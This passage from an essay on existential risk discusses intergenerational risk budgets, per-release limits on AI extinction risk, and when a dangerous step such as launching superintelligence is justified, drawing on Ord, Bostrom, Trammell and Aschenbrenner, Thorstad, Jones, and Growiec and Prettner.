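| 1 billion years, while the Earth may stay habitable | 1 in 95 million |
| 10 trillion years, while some stars still burn | 1 in 950 billion |
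| For ever | Zero |

Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for this century is nearly 16,000 times the largest of these shares.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* cites guidelines on nuclear waste from the UK National Radiological Protection Board, under which people living at any future time should have at least as much protection as people alive now. But protecting people equally doesn't guarantee long survival. If people today accepted an extinction risk of 1 per cent per century and left the same risk to everyone after them, everyone would be treated alike, but humanity would last only 100 centuries on average.

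The article also uses the board's policy to propose a limit on extinction risk that doesn't depend on long-run survival. The board would not accept a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. A consistent policy, the article argues, would find a risk above 10^−15 per year of killing everyone even less acceptable, and counting future lives would lower the limit to 10^−22. Yet 100,000 activities could each run a risk of 10^−15 per year for a billion years before using up a 10 per cent budget. Concern for people alive now can therefore set a much stricter limit on a single experiment than sustainability does.

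Equal shares are harsh on a generation that inherits serious danger. People born among large nuclear arsenals cannot immediately cut their risk to 1 in 95,000, so they can hardly have a duty to do so. One could allow them a larger share, as Ord's falling sequence does for the first century, but even that may be too small. If this century's risk is 1 in 6, it alone exceeds a 10 per cent budget, and if later centuries follow the falling sequence, the overall chance of survival is only about 75 per cent.

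A larger share of the risk budget should cover only the danger that people cannot avoid. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* rejects the argument that a new artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risks humanity already faces. It gives the example of an industry that kills 10,000 unwilling people a year and defends itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. Few would accept this defence. A high inherited risk also uses up most of the budget, leaving less room for optional risks.

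One could instead ask what would happen if every generation did the same. This is a useful question for people who regard their own gamble as a special case. Taken strictly, however, it rules out too much. If the future has no end, any constant risk leads to extinction, even one that nobody can avoid. The answer also depends on what counts as "the same". The generation that first builds a dangerous technology takes a step that no later generation can repeat. It might say that any generation may run a 5 per cent risk for an equally important invention. The chance of surviving ten such inventions is 60 per cent, but the chance of surviving a hundred is 0.6 per cent. To apply the test, people would have to guess how many dangerous inventions are still to come.

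### Many separate decisions

A generation takes its risks through many separate decisions, and it can use up its share even if no single decision looks outrageous. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction from AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to one release at a time. If 2 per cent were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for each of its successors, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. He says that after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. At 2 per cent per release, the chance of survival falls below 50 per cent after 35 releases and to 13 per cent after 100.

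This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that each release carries a 2 per cent risk even after people have survived all the earlier ones. Suppose there were a 2 per cent chance that all systems of a certain kind are deadly, and the first release would reveal whether they were. Surviving it would then show that the others were safe, so the total risk would be 2 per cent however many releases followed. But developers keep making their systems more capable, and the safety of a weaker system is limited evidence that a stronger one is safe. So the risk could rise from one release to the next as easily as fall.

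To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2 per cent, companies would have to limit the risk of each to about 1 in 1,700. But they don't know how many releases there will be, so they cannot set the right limit in advance. A limit on each release would also be easy to evade, because a company could divide one large release into several small ones.

Companies are far from managing risk this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of how developers handle the dangers of the most advanced AI, finds that the best current practice is to judge risks by capability thresholds, or limits on what a system can do. Companies often leave no safety margin for errors in their assessments. Methods for judging a system's overall risk remain underdeveloped, and it is unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. A risk budget would also require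 someone to add up the risks of systems from rival companies.

### How large should the budget be?

The arithmetic shows what a 90 per cent chance of survival requires, but not why people should aim for 90 per cent rather than 50 or 99. On the expected-value approach, no such figure is special, because raising the total risk from 10 to 11 per cent loses as much expected value as raising it from zero to 1 per cent. One should therefore compare each increase in risk with its benefits. Someone who wants a fixed limit needs another reason for it, such as fairness between generations or a belief that people will bend any rule that allows exceptions.

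A fixed limit can also encourage complacency. People within it may think they are entitled to use up the rest, while people who have exceeded it may think further caution is pointless. The radiation board's policy is better designed because it sets an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 per year on the risk of serious harm to health, but also requires efforts to reduce the risk until it is below 1 in a million. An existential risk budget could likewise set a maximum and still oblige people to stay well below it where they can.

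The value of the future depends on more than survival. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against Bostrom's view that reducing existential risk should be the sole priority of people who care equally about all times. It concludes that this focus would be justified if likely futures were sharply divided in value, but that many choices can greatly affect the long-term future in other ways. Suppose one policy gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 100, and another gives it an 89 per cent chance of a future worth 110. The expected values are 90 and about 98. A strict 10 per cent risk budget would rule out the second policy even though its expected value is higher. This is a serious objection to a rigid limit, but acting on it carelessly would be dangerous, because people who want to take a gamble can easily persuade themselves that it will lead to a better world.

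Even if people agreed on a limit, they would struggle to tell whether they were keeping to it. Friederich and Symons (2022), in *Operationalising sustainability*, describe a dilemma for anyone defining sustainability for official use. If officials define an activity as sustainable when it preserves a particular stock of capital, they can measure whether it does so, but there is no reason to assume that preserving that stock will be best for future people. If they instead define an activity as sustainable when it is likely to lead to a good future, they have no reliable way to identify such activities.

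A risk budget faces the same dilemma, because nobody can measure existential risk directly. Historians have studied the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 for decades, yet Ord still puts the chance that it would have led to nuclear war with the Soviet Union at between 10 and 50 per cent. The chance that such a war would have ended civilisation is also a guess. A government that cannot measure a past risk to within a factor of five has little hope of proving that its future risk will stay below 1 in 95,000. Friederich and Symons suggest using narrow measures, such as a product's lifetime greenhouse gas emissions. Governments could similarly manage existential risk by limiting things they can count, such as missiles ready to launch within minutes. These limits would be easier to enforce, but they would cover only dangers people already know about.

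### Spending more now to lower later risks

Any rule that looks only at the risk in a generation's own century can also lead to bad choices. Suppose humanity faces a risk of 1 per cent per century for the next hundred centuries, and so has a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. People alive now could take a gamble that carries a 10 per cent risk but, if it succeeds, cuts the risk to 0.01 per cent per century. This would raise the chance of surviving the whole period to about 89 per cent. Equal shares would forbid the gamble, although it more than doubles humanity's chance of survival.

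It makes more sense to judge a generation by how much its choices change the total risk over all time. A generation could then run a higher risk in its own century if that lowered later risks by more and there was no safer way to lower them. But this exception is easy to abuse, because the danger would come at once and the promised safety would depend partly on what people do centuries later.

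## Can a dangerous step be justified because it makes later generations safer?

Someone who defends a dangerous step because it will make later generations safer is asking one generation to take extra risk for the sake of others. How good that exchange is depends partly on whether waiting could make the step less dangerous.

People could follow one of three paths. On path A, they never take the step, and the risk of extinction stays at 1 per cent per century. On path B, they take it at once, at a 10 per cent risk in the first century, and if they survive, the risk falls to 0.01 per cent per century. A rule of equal shares in a risk budget would forbid this gamble. On path C, they spend the first century making the step safer, while running the usual 1 per cent risk, and take it in the second century at a 5 per cent risk. If they survive, the risk falls to 0.01 per cent per century, as on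 path B.

| Chance of surviving | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 centuries | 98.0% | 90.0% | 94.1% |
| 7 centuries | 93.2% | 89.9% | 94.0% |
| 11 centuries | 89.5% | 89.9% | 94.0% |
| 100 centuries | 36.6% | 89.1% | 93.1% |
| 1,000 centuries | 0.004% | 81.4% | 85.1% |

Humanity's chance of survival is lower on path B than on path A until the eleventh century. Path C overtakes path A in the seventh century and always gives a better chance than path B, because the chance of surviving both the wait and the step is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94 per cent, against 90 per cent for taking the step at once.

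Over a hundred centuries, the chance that some generation is killed is 63 per cent on path A and 11 per cent on path B, which includes the dangerous step. So even someone who thinks extinction is bad only for the people it kills, and not because it prevents others from being born, has a reason to take the step, provided that later victims count as much as present ones.

Path B is still hard to justify to the people alive when it begins. Their risk rises from 1 to 10 per cent, and most of the added safety comes after they die. Hansson's rule would require an official to explain to Ms Smith why she should bear this risk, and the safety of people in the year 4000 does not benefit her. Path C leaves her risk at 1 per cent but exposes people in the second century to a 5 per cent risk, when they would have faced only 0.01 per cent if their ancestors had taken the step and survived. Those people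 could at least decide for themselves whether to take the step.

The promised safety may also fail to arrive, leaving the risk after path B's gamble at 1 per cent per century. Given that possibility, path B is better than path A over twenty centuries only if the chance of the promised safety is at least 48 per cent. Over a hundred centuries, a 6 per cent chance is enough. People who look far enough ahead can therefore use a doubtful benefit to justify a large and certain danger.

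### How long to wait

If surviving the step would make humanity permanently safe, the chance of long-run survival is the chance of lasting until the step multiplied by the chance of surviving it. Waiting lowers the first number and may raise the second. People should therefore wait as long as the chance of surviving the step is growing proportionally faster than background risk is accumulating. In symbols, if *p* is the chance of surviving the step and *h* is the background hazard rate, they should wait while

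(growth in *p* per year) / *p* > *h*.

Path C passes this test because waiting a century raises *p* from 90 to 95 per cent, a proportional gain of 5.6 per cent, while the background risk of that century is 1 per cent. If the danger of the step halved again in each later century, people should wait three centuries in all and then take the step at a risk of 1.25 per cent. Waiting a fourth century would raise *p* by only about 0.6 per cent, which is less than that century's background risk.

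Suppose instead that the danger of the step falls by a tenth of its current level each year, and that the background risk, *h*, is 0.1 per cent a year. The best time to act is when the danger has fallen to *h*/(*h* + 0.1), which is about 1 per cent. Starting from 10 per cent, that takes about 22 years, and the overall chance of survival is nearly 97 per cent instead of 90. But a government that feared for its own survival might put its background risk at 1 per cent a year. By the same formula, it would act when the danger was still 9 per cent. A safety technique that cut the danger from 12 to 8 per cent could then do harm, because such a government would go ahead when it would otherwise have waited.

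A current dispute about AI depends on the same quantities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants developers to improve their systems more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks a short slowdown would achieve too little. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years, which probably requires an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter than that (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). They disagree about how quickly safety research can reduce the danger. Neither could settle the question with the formula alone, because time helps only if people use it to make the step safer.

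Alarmingly, the rule can also justify a step that would almost certainly kill everyone alive. If the background risk never falls, extinction is certain in the end, so the rule favours any gamble with a chance of permanent safety over waiting for ever. Suppose a step carries a 99 per cent risk of extinction, nobody can make it safer, and survivors would face a risk of only 0.01 per cent per century. The expected length of humanity's future is then 100 centuries if people take the step and 99 if they stay on path A. Anyone who cares only about the expected number of centuries should therefore take the step.

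Few people would accept this. One explanation is that the rule counts only humanity's survival, whereas Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence also considers what people now alive stand to gain or lose. Another is that it would be reckless to accept a 99 per cent risk because of a prediction, covering thousands of years, that the background risk will never fall. On path A, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten more centuries, and might find a safer way to lower the background risk in that time.

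### Moving through danger faster

Developing advanced technology in general could be a dangerous step of this kind. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it is often a mistake to assume, as many people do, that slower progress must be safer if new technologies are dangerous. In the simplest model in the December 2024 version of their paper, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Each level has its own mix of dangers and protections, such as engineered diseases and vaccines, and progress takes humanity through the levels in a fixed order.

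Cumulative risk is then the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. Suppose humanity will spend 50 years at a level that carries a 0.1 per cent risk per year and another 50 at a level that carries 0.3 per cent per year, and will then be safe. The total is 5 + 15, or 20 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, humanity spends only 25 years at each level, and the total falls to 10 per cent.

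The faster path would take people through the worst period earlier and get them out of it sooner. Between the 25th and the 50th year, they would face three times the annual risk they would have faced on the slower path, so the faster path would look like a mistake to those living through it.

Stopping at the first level would keep the annual risk at 0.1 per cent, and for the first hundred years the total risk would be no higher than on either of the other paths. But the risk would keep adding up after that, and the chance of surviving for ever would be zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might fall, but people would again have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the dangers of early biotechnology. If this happened often enough, one repetition would presumably end in catastrophe.

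If later levels of technology never become safe enough, the risks add up without limit, and a temporary acceleration of progress leaves the chance of surviving for ever at zero. A permanent acceleration can sometimes raise that chance. Suppose the risk per century is 1 per cent divided by the level of technology, which starts at one. The risks add up without limit if the level rises by one each century, but to only 2 per cent if it doubles each century.

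The model supports the claim that if humanity is heading for safety, it is better to get there sooner, but it gives no reason to think humanity is heading there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that if progress has so far made the world more dangerous, anyone who speeds it up on the basis of this model alone is relying on "blind hope".

### Richer societies may buy more safety

Their second model is meant to supply a reason. In this model, technology sets the most that people could consume, and a planner decides how much of it to give up for safety, by banning risky products or paying for things like pandemic detection. Better technology always raises the hazard rate unless people respond by giving up more for safety. In the main numerical example, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate, while halving the share of potential consumption that people consume cuts it to a quarter.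 If technology doubles and people spend all of the gain on safety, they consume as much as before and the hazard rate halves.

At first the planner spends nothing on safety, because people are poor and value extra consumption highly. The hazard rate rises as technology advances. Later, people have most of what they want and a more valuable future to lose, so they give up more and more consumption for safety, and the hazard rate falls. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed one for pollution.

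Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if each doubling of consumption adds less to well-being than the one before. If every doubling adds the same amount, the hazard rate still falls, but too slowly to keep the total risk finite. If later doublings add more, the hazard rate settles above zero. In that case faster growth can shorten humanity's expected life, since a poor society might have run a very small risk for a very long time.

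Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model from 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set the present risk at 0.1 per cent a year, as the Stern Review did. The risk peaks about a century after the start and then declines, eventually by 0.4 per cent of its level each year, which halves it about every 170 years. To reduce the risk, people give up much of their potential consumption, which grows by 2 per cent a year, while actual consumption grows by only 0.8 per cent in the long run. The chance of surviving for ever, from today, is about 65 per cent. They chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so neither the 65 per cent nor the date of the peak is a forecast.

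Jumping ten years ahead in technology today would raise that 65 per cent by about 0.7 percentage points, but on the same numbers it would also raise the risk over the next ten years from about 1.1 to 1.3 per cent. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of an early draft remarked that the risk of extinction over the first hundred years seemed to go up when growth was faster. The trade-off resembles path B on a much smaller scale, except that the people who run the extra risk also become richer.

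The planner need not care much about distant generations to choose more safety. In the simulation, she discounts well-being by 2 per cent a year and becomes careful mainly because people are richer. She also becomes more careful when she expects faster growth later, because there is more to lose. In this model, making people permanently richer can affect safety in much the same way as lowering the discount rate, which is what those who want governments to protect the far future usually argue for.

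### When each invention is the danger

Both models treat danger as a state risk. The economist Charles Jones made the opposite assumption in his 2016 "Russian roulette" model, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner use as their starting point for transition risk. In his model, existing technology is harmless, but each new invention carries some chance of catastrophe, like another pull of the trigger. If ten inventions carry a 1 per cent risk each, the chance of surviving them all is 90.4 per cent, whether they arrive over ten years or a thousand. The only way to improve the odds is to stop inventing, and stopping after five inventions raises the chance of survival to 95.1 per cent.

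Jones found that if extra consumption loses value quickly enough, people should stop at some level of technology and stay there. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when to continue rapid progress in AI and when to stop. In this model, too, the total risk depends on how far people go but not on how fast they get there.

In practice, the speed of progress probably does affect the total risk. If twice as many dangerous experiments take place each year, inspectors may miss more mistakes, and the annual risk may more than double. The whole sequence of experiments then becomes more dangerous. If the annual risk less than doubles, for example because one warning system covers all the experiments, the sequence becomes safer.

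When state and transition risks both exist, the safest speed may lie between the slowest and the fastest. Suppose that at the present speed, the next stage of technological development carries 8 percentage points of state risk and 2 of transition risk, and that doubling the speed makes each invention twice as dangerous.

| Speed | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the present speed | 16 | 1 | 17 |
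| Present speed | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Twice the present speed | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Four times the present speed | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the abstract of their later version, from December 2025, that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, transition risk can limit the safest rate, but the rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. This holds for survival over all time. For people concerned with the next two or three centuries, stopping growth may well be safer, because they would avoid the dangerous inventions and the state risk would have less time to add up.

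When Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner to the transition model, acceleration lowers total risk under a wider range of conditions, at least after people have begun spending on safety. This is partly because a single sacrifice can protect against several dangers at once. For example, monitoring waste water for new diseases works equally well whether two risky biological experiments happen together or one after the other. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that they overstate this effect, since two laboratories need two sets of safety equipment.

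### How faster progress could backfire

The argument for speed assumes that everything relevant to risk speeds up together, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it does not. In their example, the hazard rate is the danger of current technology, which grows over time, multiplied by a safety factor, which shrinks in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*)², where *t* is the time elapsed. The safety factor might reflect treaties and institutions whose improvement does not depend on how fast technology advances.

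Suppose the risk of extinction per century is proportional to danger divided by protection, and starts at 1 per cent. Protection grows as (1 + *t*)², where *t* is in centuries. If danger grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the hazard rates add up to 2 per cent over all time, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 98 per cent. If faster research makes danger grow as (1 + *t*) to the power 1.5, the hazard rates add up without limit and the chance is zero. The faster path would be more dangerous from the start, although extinction would not become more likely than survival for about 1,270 centuries.

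This example is a strong reason to choose which technologies to speed up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk from pandemics more than any change in the overall pace of technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly argues that if transformative AI could arrive soon, even a few years' lead for protective technologies could be quite valuable.

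The second model also assumes that the planner strikes the best balance between consumption and safety. Real governments have reasons to spend too little on safety. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the politician Andrew Leigh points out that when one country makes extinction less likely, every country benefits, so each hopes that others will pay. Future people cannot vote or buy insurance. Firms can sell new capabilities, while much of the benefit of their safety work goes to rivals and later generations.

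Competition can increase the danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can). When the market is large enough, the firms race even though the expected value of winning is negative. Greater wealth would not obviously discourage such a race, since a richer world is also a larger market.

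The world seems to spend far less on reducing existential risk than could be justified. Ord estimated that in 2020 it spent about $100 million a year specifically on this, roughly a millionth of its output. Leigh reports a 2025 calculation by Jones that spending 1 per cent of output to reduce the risk from AI can be justified even if future generations count for nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think Ord's figure is far too low as a measure of total effort, because it leaves out the consumption that people forgo when governments restrict risky products. But even a hundred times Ord's figure would be only about 0.01 per cent of output.

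Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slowing technology reduces cumulative risk only if policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of becoming rich sooner. Their critics do have to show this, but on these figures it doesn't look hard to show. They also say that their paper is no argument against regulation. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner, and with some versions of the hazard rate the best policy eventually stops consumption from growing.

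### Is this a time of perils?

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that many civilisations might become able to destroy themselves, and that some would learn to set limits and pass safely through a "time of perils". The long-run case for path B depends on something like this being true, because the step is worthwhile only if the danger stays low afterwards.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, sees a tension in the view that we live in a time of perils, when existential risk is high but will soon fall. People who think the risk is high today usually blame powerful new technologies. Future technologies will probably be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain why people will soon learn to control what they invent.

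Some of his critics reply that history makes a temporary peak in risk less surprising. Humanity's long survival shows that the risk was once very low. One study that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite puts the natural risk below 1 in 870,000 per year. If the risk has recently become high, it may stay high or fall again, and it isn't obvious why only a fall should need special evidence. Similarly, people who catch a dangerous disease generally die or recover, and rarely spend decades with a 1 in 5 chance of dying each year.

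This reply is partly right, but the risk might fall slowly, fall only by half, or rise again with the next invention. To match path B, it would have to fall from 20 per cent per century to 0.01 per cent, a factor of 2,000, and then stay there. The comparison with illness also relies on the usual outcome, recovery, which a patient who may die cannot assume.

Thorstad then considers why the risk might fall so far. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by becoming more united. A united humanity would consider the harm that extinction does to everyone, whereas a single country considers only its own people. But for a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, unity would make preventing extinction at most twenty times more important, which Thorstad thinks is far too little to reduce the risk that far. His figure measures how much people would have at stake, though,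 and a modest increase in the stakes could lead them to ban a weapon altogether. His stronger objection is that nobody has described in detail how greater wisdom would come about or how it would make people safe.

He considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils. His main objection to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version was that it made consumption the source of danger, whereas the people most worried about extinction blame technologies such as AI and synthetic biology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this criticism, and it largely does, because in it better technology raises the hazard rate directly.

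Another of Thorstad's objections still applies to the newer model, which assumes that people can always reduce the risk by spending the gains from new technology on safety. Some safety measures are themselves dangerous. For example, protecting the Earth from asteroids would require learning to deflect them, and Ord and others fear that someone could use the same technique to send one towards the Earth. If enough dangers are like this, spending more on safety will not be enough to reduce the risk.

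Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, since such disasters are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord estimates that all natural risks together pose only a 1 in 10,000 chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 from all sources, mostly engineered diseases and AI. Even if settlement removed every natural risk, the total would hardly change.

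Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage every other danger. If so, building it would be like the step on path B, and the system that might kill everyone would also provide the promised safety.

A step that succeeds completely may still bring much less safety than path B if it removes only one of several dangers. Suppose half of path A's 1 per cent risk comes from nuclear war and half from engineered diseases. A step that permanently ended the threat of nuclear war, again at a 10 per cent risk in the first century, would leave a risk of 0.5 per cent in every later century. The chance of having survived would stay below path A's for the first nineteen centuries, and the chance of surviving a hundred centuries would be 55 per cent, compared with 89 per cent on path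 B.

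## May people alive today accept a gamble for their own benefit?

On path B, people run a 10 per cent risk of extinction mainly so that later generations will be safer. People may also gamble because they expect to gain themselves, and if they lose, later generations never exist. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out when people now alive should want to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It counts only the interests of people who already exist, which is a narrow person-affecting view. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom had argued that cutting existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of ten million years. In the 2026 paper, he finds that delays of a few years are often best, and that launching can make sense while the risk is still high.

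### Surgery on a dying patient

Bostrom thinks AI development is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make. Without an operation, a patient with severe heart disease can expect to live a few more months. The operation might kill him, but if it succeeds he will have many more years. He is dying anyway, unlike the player of Russian roulette, who would have been fine if he had left the gun alone. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

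His first calculation compares launching at once with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes that everyone's chance of dying falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

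(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below 97.1 per cent. At that limit, everyone has a 97.1 per cent chance of dying at once and a 2.9 per cent chance of living for another 1,400 years on average, and the expected value is still 40 years.

The limit depends heavily on how much people would gain. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33.3 per cent. If life were also twice as good afterwards, it would be 66.7 per cent. Bostrom has since said in discussion that the first calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97 per cent, not that a risk that high is acceptable.

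### When to operate

Existing people may do better to wait if a launch is becoming safer, just as a patient may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the danger of a launch by a fixed proportion each year, while people keep dying of other causes. If the danger starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, existing people do best to wait 9.4 years. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, they should launch immediately, because most of them would die before waiting had helped much. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, they do best to wait 1.7 years.

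This is the same rule as for a dangerous step that makes humanity permanently safe, except that the background risk is now each person's own chance of dying. The model sets that chance at 2.5 per cent a year, which gives an average remaining life of 40 years. If the danger falls by a tenth each year, existing people should launch once it reaches about 19 per cent. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a common assumption for extinction, the same rule means waiting until the danger is about 1 per cent.

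Bostrom then changes how he values an extra year of life. He discounts later years by 3 per cent a year, and assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good and that each further year adds less value than the one before. The table applies these changes one after another, with the danger falling by a tenth each year. The waiting times are from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the limits in the second column follow from its formulas.

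| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Later years discounted at 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life is also twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 25% |
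| Extra years also lose value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting more than halves the 97 per cent limit, because most of the 1,400 years are centuries away. It changes the waiting times less. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, launching immediately is best under all four sets of assumptions.

The model's simplified death rate of 2.5 per cent a year makes waiting look worse than it is. If 170,000 people die each day, only about 0.8 per cent of the population dies each year. This low rate is compatible with an average of 40 remaining years because most people now alive will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.8 per cent and the danger falling by a tenth each year, the rule would be to launch when the danger was down to about 6 per cent instead of 19. The right figure is somewhere in between, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they grow older.

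### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research will probably progress unevenly. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet deployed it widely, because researchers can then test the real system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, the danger falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, then at 25 per cent for a year, and then at 5 per cent or less. The best pause is then 1.3 years if the danger is 20 per cent when such a system first exists, and under four months if it is 5 per cent.

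Bostrom sums up the resulting policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then being prepared to pause before full deployment. Reaching it quickly can be dangerous. Suppose such a system is ten years away, an immediate launch would carry a 50 per cent risk of extinction, and research reduces that risk by 5 per cent a year during those ten years. If developers keep to that schedule and then pause for 1.3 years, the risk at launch is about 16 per cent. If they could build the system now and paused for the same 1.3 years, the risk would be about 26 per cent. On Bostrom's assumptions, existing people should prefer the second course, accepting ten percentage points more risk of extinction to get the benefits ten years earlier.

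He is more cautious about pauses in practice. An early pause might discredit later ones, and a badly enforced one might move the work to less careful developers or to the military. He also warns that a temporary ban could become permanent. He finds a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive, since it ends by itself when competitors catch up. But he admits that current leads are only a few months long, so developers who race to carry out the first half of the slogan may find it hard to slow down for the second.

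### The old and the young

Some people now alive have far more or far less than the average of 40 years left, so their interests conflict. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. A woman of 80 with eight years left would gain life expectancy at any risk below 71 per cent. For a man of 20 with sixty years left, the limit is 25 per cent. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one.

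Many theories of fairness give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom thinks this favours launching even earlier, because people who will die soon are badly off. This conclusion depends on judging people by their prospects before the launch. If the launch fails, the worst-off people will be the small children it kills, because they will have had the shortest lives. Someone who gives priority to the worst off ex post, by what actually happens to people, could use the same principle to argue for waiting.

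Bostrom considers a related "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. On this view it is better to wait much longer, because the young risk losing the normal lifespan that the old have already had. He rejects it, partly because people's reluctance to live much longer may come from the illness and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but little evidence about whether extending lives by centuries is worth endangering children.

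The average also does not show how the gains would be shared. If only one person in twenty received the 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 108 years. Launching would raise the average at any risk below 63 per cent, even though 95 per cent of people would be risking their lives without any chance of living longer. Bostrom's models assume that everyone benefits, and he sets aside the question of who would profit most.

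### More money or more years

Economists who ask a similar question often recommend much more caution. In Jones's *The AI Dilemma*, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises it, the best duration depends greatly on how quickly extra consumption loses value.

Economists measure this with a coefficient of *relative risk aversion*. If people become twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when the coefficient is 1, and a quarter as much when it is 2. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent annual risk, and that a year of life is at first worth six times a year's consumption. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1 per cent risk of losing it then cancels a 10 per cent gain in consumption.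 With a coefficient of 1, that takes 40 years, and the total risk is 33 per cent. With a coefficient of 2, it takes about four and a half years, and the total risk is about 4 per cent.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compare a world in which consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year with one in which AI has taken over the main economic decisions and growth is far faster. They calculate the highest chance of immediate extinction that a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for the faster growth. They also calculate how far off extinction would have to be for the planner to accept AI that was certain to cause it eventually. The table gives their results for growth of 30 per cent a year and a discount rate of 3 per cent.

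| Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years after the takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner consider a risk-aversion coefficient above 1 realistic because most estimates for individuals support it. With such a coefficient, well-being has an upper limit, however rich people become. At 1.5 or 2, the planner accepts almost no risk of immediate extinction and may prefer not to develop the technology if the danger cannot be removed.

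These tiny limits also depend on how close people already are to the greatest possible well-being. The published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they would need for life to have any value. With a coefficient of 1.5, they already enjoy 99.5 per cent of the maximum, so even enormous wealth can add very little. If life instead lost its value at a fiftieth of present consumption, the same calculation would allow a risk of nearly 9 per cent. The planner would still be far more cautious than Bostrom's patient, but it would be an exaggeration to say that the planner accepts "almost no risk".

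They disagree mainly because the economists model the benefit as extra money, while Bostrom models it as extra years of life. More money adds little to the life of someone already rich, but an extra decade may be as good as the first. Bostrom does let extra years lose value, but slowly, using a coefficient of 0.26 taken from studies of how people value length of life. At that rate, doubling the length of a life makes it about 1.7 times as valuable. He notes that Jones, too, finds a much higher total risk tolerable if AI also reduces mortality.

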